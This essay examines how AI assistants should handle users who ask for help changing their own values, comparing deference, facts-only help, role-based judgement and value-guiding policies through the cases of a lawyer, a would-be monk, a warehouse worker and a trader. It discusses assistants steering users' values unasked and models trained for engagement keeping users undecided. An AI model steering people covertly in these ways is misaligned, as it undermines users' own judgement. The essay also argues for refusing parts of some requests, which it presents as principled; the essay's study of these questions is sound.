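Kanwal and Tran say their five constraints are "not uniquely correct", and they leave open the size of each limit and the choice of comparison. They also accept that comparing someone with how they would have developed alone is inadequate when that development involves addiction, violence or discrimination. Someone must therefore decide which paths are harmful enough to justify more influence. In Kanwal and Tran's model, designers and institutions structure the interaction, including how the AI presents information and frames options, so many of these decisions would fall to them by default.

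That gives a developer a good deal of power over people who want to change. Tomašev and colleagues show how in another extension of their model, where a fixed set of values chosen by the developer also pulls on M. Suppose the developer distrusts religious obedience and chooses values that match the ones the young man is trying to leave. If those values pull on M as strongly as his own do, and the other numbers stay the same, he stops two-fifths of the way to the values he wants, however long he waits. Faster personalisation would weaken the developer's pull.

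Developers still have to set some limits. The man shouldn't be able to waive epistemic integrity, any more than the lawyer could authorise an invented study. The trader shouldn't decide how much his own change may cost other people. Limits like these need public reasons that users and outsiders can challenge. They could be part of the norms of an assistant's role.

The man can reasonably set most of the other limits himself. He could tell the assistant how fast he wants to change, which commitments it should leave alone, and who else should notice if he starts to seem unlike himself. He might say, "I want to stop measuring people by what they earn, but I still want to pay for my daughter's degree. Check with me every month, and if I've stopped seeing my brother, ask me why." He should be free to revise these limits later, but he should choose them before the help begins, while the assistant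 has had little influence on what he considers too far.

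## Deferring, questioning and resisting in practice

Someone who sets limits on how an assistant may change him trusts it to keep to those limits, and whether it does will depend largely on its developer. Developers can't foresee every request of this kind, so they need a general policy. Four policies are worth comparing, though each has seriously bad results for some people.

### Four policies

An assistant could do as people ask unless the change would harm someone else. The best argument for this policy is that people know far more about their lives than an assistant does, and will have to live with the result. It also keeps the developer's opinions about religion and ambition out of the decision. The policy works worst when the request really comes from another person. Suppose a woman writes, "Help me need my friends less. My boyfriend says I'm clingy." She is an adult and nobody else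 would suffer, so an assistant following this policy writes her a six-week programme for seeing less of her friends, even though they are the people most likely to notice if something is wrong.

A more cautious developer could let the assistant supply facts and plans but never help change anyone's values. The lawyer would get figures on partners' hours and a list of firms with part-time posts, but no help with wanting the partnership less. This would give the assistant fewer chances to introduce its own values. The distinction is hard to maintain, though, because leaving at six every Tuesday is a plan, and the lawyer would adopt it partly to change what she cares about. The policy would also deny help to people with excellent reasons for wanting to change. A man who has left a white supremacist group might still feel disgust when a black colleague sits down beside him, and want to be rid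 of it. The assistant could look up a support group for him but would have to stop there.

Another possibility is to act as a good assistant would, using judgement in each case. A good assistant would ask the woman what her boyfriend has been saying, and would help the man. But a role can have bad norms. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens dismisses two Jewish maids because his employer wants them gone. His instincts are against it, but he thinks a good butler keeps such feelings out of his work.

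Finally, an assistant could guide people towards better values whether or not they ask. Defenders of this approach can say that an assistant influences people's values anyway, so it might as well aim at good ones. Such an assistant might have protected Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim. But its designers would have to know which values are better. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and an assistant that followed expert opinion in 1960 would have persistently steered gay men towards treatment everywhere it was used.

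OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company rejects something close to this. OpenAI says its goal is to benefit humanity, but that its models shouldn't pursue that goal on their own. It says that if it trained them to follow only the instructions it considered socially beneficial, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company arguably does some of this already when it decides which requests its models must refuse, but outsiders can read and criticise a published list of refusals, which they can't do with a judgement the model makes privately in each conversation.

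The policies treat the four invented cases differently:

| | Do as asked, within the limits of harm | Facts and plans only | Good assistant | Guide towards better values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Helps | Compares jobs and hours | Helps | Helps, if its designers rank family above status |
| Young man | Helps | Explains how to apply | Asks about the weekends, then helps in stages | Depends on what its designers think of religious obedience |
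| Warehouse worker | Helps her mind less | Looks for other jobs | Does both | May try to keep her angry |
| Trader | Depends on whether the harm is definite enough | Offers a plan for better sleep | Helps with sleep and a change of job, but not with losing his sympathy | Tries to strengthen his sympathy |

The good-assistant column looks the most sensible, but that is partly because its entries are based on a particular view of what a good assistant does, and that view needs to be defended.

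### The norms of the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, while a general-purpose assistant should live up to "the normative ideal of a good assistant". They think a single reward function suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade off their values on one scale. They also find it unclear what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with a person whose preferences change or conflict across contexts.

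A standard based on the assistant's role avoids that difficulty. If a good assistant is honest, careful and respectful of people's decisions, it should treat the lawyer that way both in January, when she prizes status, and in December, when she may not. It still has to pay close attention to what she values at each time, but her values don't define what counts as doing the job well. It can therefore help her change them without changing its own aim.

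This doesn't settle how much the assistant should help her, and people will disagree about that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people often contest such standards, and want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, which they distinguish from adding up people's preferences. Suppose seven in ten users dislike monasteries. An assistant trained on their pooled ratings might discourage the young man. But if the same users were asked what rule an assistant should follow for everybody, most might agree that it should help adults pursue any lawful religion, because they would want the same protection themselves.

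A negotiated role would also improve on Stevens's, since the maids would have had a say in it. But people may not agree on much. A monk, a psychologist and a mother who lost her son to a cult could all agree that the assistant mustn't lie to the young man. They would probably disagree about how many questions it should ask him before helping, which is most of what a developer needs to know. And it is hard to see who would negotiate for the people who go hungry when the trader does well.

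Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many AI systems with different standards, which would ease some of this disagreement. A diocese could offer one assistant and a humanist charity another, each open about its outlook. That would suit someone who already knows what they want to become, but it would suit the young man less well, because his choice of assistant might determine in advance what answer he gets.

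### Therapists, teachers, clergy and friends

People asked one another for this kind of help long before AI assistants existed, and several professions have rules about it. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics tells counsellors to be aware of their own values and avoid imposing them on clients. But in a 1955 study of 12 psychotherapy patients, the psychologist David Rosenthal found that those who improved tended to move towards their therapists' moral views on matters such as sex and aggression. The sample is too small to establish much, but the finding suggests that therapists can pass on their values without meaning to.

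Teachers are more open about trying to change what people value. A good music teacher wants a bored student to come to love Brahms. Under the code of the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, teachers must not deliberately distort their subject or unreasonably deny students access to varying points of view. By that standard, an assistant could teach the young man to appreciate obedience as monks do, as long as it didn't hide the fact that some monks have left.

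Clergy are the least neutral of these advisers, yet Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, wrote an unusually strict rule against steering. His *Spiritual Exercises*, written partly as a manual for people who lead religious retreats, tells them not to urge anyone on retreat towards poverty or vows more than towards the opposite. They should also warn anyone full of fervour against a hasty vow. Ignatius had no objection to encouraging suitable people to enter religious life at other times, but he thought God should deal with the person directly during the retreat. A secular version of this advice is that whoever a person relies on most while making a decision should be the most careful not to push.

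Friends have no code of conduct, but they know things an adviser doesn't. A friend can tell the lawyer that she says this every January, or that she said the same about giving up the violin and regretted it for years. Friends also have interests of their own. A man's drinking companions may not be the best people to ask whether he should care less about going out, because they may want his company.

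An assistant can borrow from all of these roles, but one important difference is that it advises many more people. Suppose a thousand priests, counsellors and friends each advise ten men about joining an order. Some lean towards joining and others against it, so many of their biases cancel out. If a single model advised the same ten thousand men and lowered each man's chance of joining by five percentage points, about 500 fewer would join. Someone reading any one conversation probably wouldn't notice the bias. OpenAI (2025) raised a related worry in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which tells its models not to avoid topics in ways that could shut out some viewpoints if repeated at scale.

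An assistant may also know very little about the person. A counsellor can see that the lawyer has lost weight and keeps checking her phone, but the assistant has only what she chose to type, and perhaps some notes from earlier conversations. This is a reason for it to ask more questions, and to hold its objections less firmly, since the facts it lacks may well support her.

The company behind an assistant can profit from users who keep coming back, just as a therapist can profit from returning clients. The American Psychological Association's code tells psychologists to end therapy when a client no longer needs it or isn't benefiting, and a licensing board can discipline a therapist who ignores such rules. People who use assistants depend more on the developer's own promises. OpenAI's 2025 text forbids models to pursue revenue for the company. In one of its examples, a user who is short of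 money asks about a paid plan, and the model should say that the free one may still work well for them.

A lawyer who has settled how she wants to live may write to the assistant less often, which creates a subtler conflict. If a company trained its models to keep people talking, the models could learn to keep her undecided, even if nobody planned it. Whatever the cause, Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) reports that AI's potential to undermine users' own judgement appears to be increasing. An assistant helping someone change a value should therefore follow the psychologists' code and raise the question of stopping. After three months, it could tell the lawyer that she seems to be managing well without it.

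### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is one developer's attempt to write such norms down. The version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The Spec therefore now relies partly on the kind of norms Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, so the disputes about those norms also apply to it.

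The new version firmly protects autonomy. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. As in Alice's case, the model may only raise possible regrets and help people reflect. It can ask plenty of questions, but it can't secretly guide people towards better values. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish.

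The 2025 Spec covers steering in more detail. It says a model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or emphasising some views selectively. It also counts refusing to discuss controversial topics as steering, which is in tension with the facts-and-plans policy. In one example, a user who may be falling out of love asks whether to end the relationship. The model should say that only the user can decide, and ask when the feelings began to change. In another, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," and the model should make the case for taxes, because the Spec permits most persuasion on request.

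The 2025 text has a separate rule against flattery, which says a model should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The 2026 version lets users ask for a particular perspective, but says the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. So the young man could ask for the best Benedictine case for obedience and get it, but the model shouldn't start to sound more devout just because he has become more devout.

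Under the 2025 provisions on wellbeing, models should support people's ties to others and watch for signs of mania or delusion. Suppose a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow. The model should suggest rest and a talk with a professional or someone the user trusts, and it shouldn't search for flights. Mowshowitz judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so most of this guidance probably still applies. Among the smaller revisions in between, an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters here because a wish to change one's values can rest on such a premise.

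None of these provisions deals directly with someone who wants help changing what they care about. Neither Newsroom America's account of the 2026 changes nor *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions such requests. The existing rules can be extended to cover some of them. If a model may argue someone out of an opinion about taxes, it can presumably argue the lawyer out of her respect for partnerships. But the tax example involves only argument, and she may want a routine, or reminders timed for when she is weakest. The ban on steering covers the model's own agendas, so it is unclear whether the model may emphasise facts selectively at her request.

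The guidance is even less clear about the trader's request. Under the 2025 text, models should assume that users have a weak preference for kindness and human flourishing unless there is evidence to the contrary, and his message is some evidence. In another example, the model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company and give useful context without moralising. A model could conclude from this that it should help the trader too. It could also conclude from the newer emphasis on care that it should refuse, because the people who buy the grain are among those affected.

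Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, so someone could raise this with the company. But a clear rule wouldn't guarantee the behaviour, since OpenAI also says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### The lawyer

An assistant should defer to the lawyer. She knows both values from experience, her family would probably welcome the change, and she can return to her old ambitions if she misses them. It might reply: "I'm happy to help. We could start with two evenings a week when you leave at six, chosen around things you'd be sorry to miss. I'd also suggest having lunch with someone who made partner and loves it, so you're not only hearing from me. Is there any part of your ambition you'd want to keep?"

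The last question isn't a condition of getting help. If she ignores it, the assistant should still plan the two evenings.

The assistant should ask more questions before helping if she wants to do something she can't easily undo. She can later change her mind about wanting a partnership, but if she turns one down she may not get another chance, because some firms offer it only once. If she wants to send a refusal tonight, the assistant could draft it and suggest that she reread it on Thursday before sending it.

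Pressure from others could change the answer more. Suppose she mentions that the wish began when a senior partner heard she was pregnant and told her to rethink her priorities. Her ambition may then be healthy, and the firm may be breaking the law. The assistant should tell her so before helping her become less ambitious, and she may prefer a referral to an employment lawyer. It should also pause if she has stopped enjoying many things besides status, such as work, food and friends, because she may be depressed and should see a doctor before trying to change her values.

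Harm to others is barely a concern unless the household can't manage on a lower income, in which case her husband should be part of the conversation. The assistant would have reason to resist only if she asked it to use bad methods, such as inventing evidence, or to prevent her from ever changing her mind.

### The young man

The assistant should question the young man first, then help him one stage at a time. It should ask whether he slept properly on those weekends, whether he spoke to anyone who had left, and what he thinks he is failing to understand about obedience. If his answers are reasonable, it should help him arrange the month at the house.

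His church shares some of these concerns. Catholic canon law forbids coercing anyone in choosing a state of life, and it bars superiors from admitting people with debts they can't repay. A house that ignores these safeguards is more worrying than one that is merely strict. If the superior has told him to stop speaking to his sister, the assistant should refuse to help him cut her off and should explain why, but it can keep talking with him about prayer.

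The assistant should become more cautious as the steps become harder to reverse. A month away needs little justification, but giving away his savings needs much more, and he shouldn't do that on the basis of a conversation with an AI. If he had a dependent, such as a two-year-old daughter, the assistant should decline to help him give up his income until he had arranged for her support, because he would be choosing poverty for her as well.

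An assistant should not treat a sense of calling as a symptom of mental illness, which would insult the many sane people who have one. Lack of sleep and sudden urgency are better warning signs. If a man considering religious vows writes that he has been awake for days and must give everything away by noon today, the assistant should refuse to help with the transfers and urge him to contact a doctor or someone close to him that day. It can return to the question of vows when he has recovered.

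### The warehouse worker

An assistant should give the warehouse worker relief straight away and help her search seriously for a way out of her situation. It can ask her questions while it helps, but it shouldn't make her prove that she has tried everything before she can have a quiet Sunday evening.

She can start minding again whenever she likes, but by then it may be too late to bring a legal claim against her employer, because the deadline is often only a few months. The assistant should tell her about any deadline before helping her put the supervisor out of her mind, and leave her to decide whether to let it pass.

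The assistant should also find out where the idea came from. Perhaps her manager responded to a complaint by sending her on a resilience course, and she is now asking for more help of that kind. Or perhaps her employer provides the assistant, with instructions to keep staff positive. In that case, it shouldn't pretend to serve only her interests. It should at least tell her that her employer provides it and suggest that she talk to someone independent.

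The assistant would have a reason to resist part of the request if her work were dangerous. If the supervisor makes people work beside a conveyor with a broken guard, her fear is protecting her and everyone on the shift. The assistant can help her sleep, but it shouldn't help her ignore the danger. If "I want to stop minding" turns out to mean that she sees no point in going on, she needs crisis support. The assistant should ask directly whether she is thinking of ending her life, give her a crisis line, and stay in the conversation.

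### The trader

An assistant should decline to help the trader lose his sympathy and offer to help with nearly everything else he has mentioned. It could say: "I'm not going to help you stop caring about the people who pay more for food, because I think you're seeing something real, and some of the harm would fall on them if you stopped seeing it. I do want to help you sleep. We could start on that tonight, then work out how much your positions move the price. If you decide you want a different desk, I'll help you make the case for one."

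Here a good assistant departs furthest from what its principal asks, so it should be ready to find that it is wrong. If the figures show that his trades have no real effect on what anyone pays, learning that may be all he needs. If he is already leaving the business and can't stop picturing hungry children at his own dinner table, easing the feeling would harm nobody, and the assistant should treat him much as it would the nurse on the children's ward.

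An AI has more reason to be cautious about helping a man feel less sympathy if he is under pressure to change. A manager who tells him to toughen up, for example, has a stake in the size of his trading positions. The difficulty of getting the sympathy back is another reason for caution, since a man who has stopped caring is unlikely to ask for help to start again.

If he feels so guilty that he talks about killing himself, the assistant should drop the argument about grain and focus first on keeping him safe. It should help him get through the night and reach someone who can be with him. Relieving his despair doesn't require making him indifferent to other people, and he can decide what to do about his job once he is safe.
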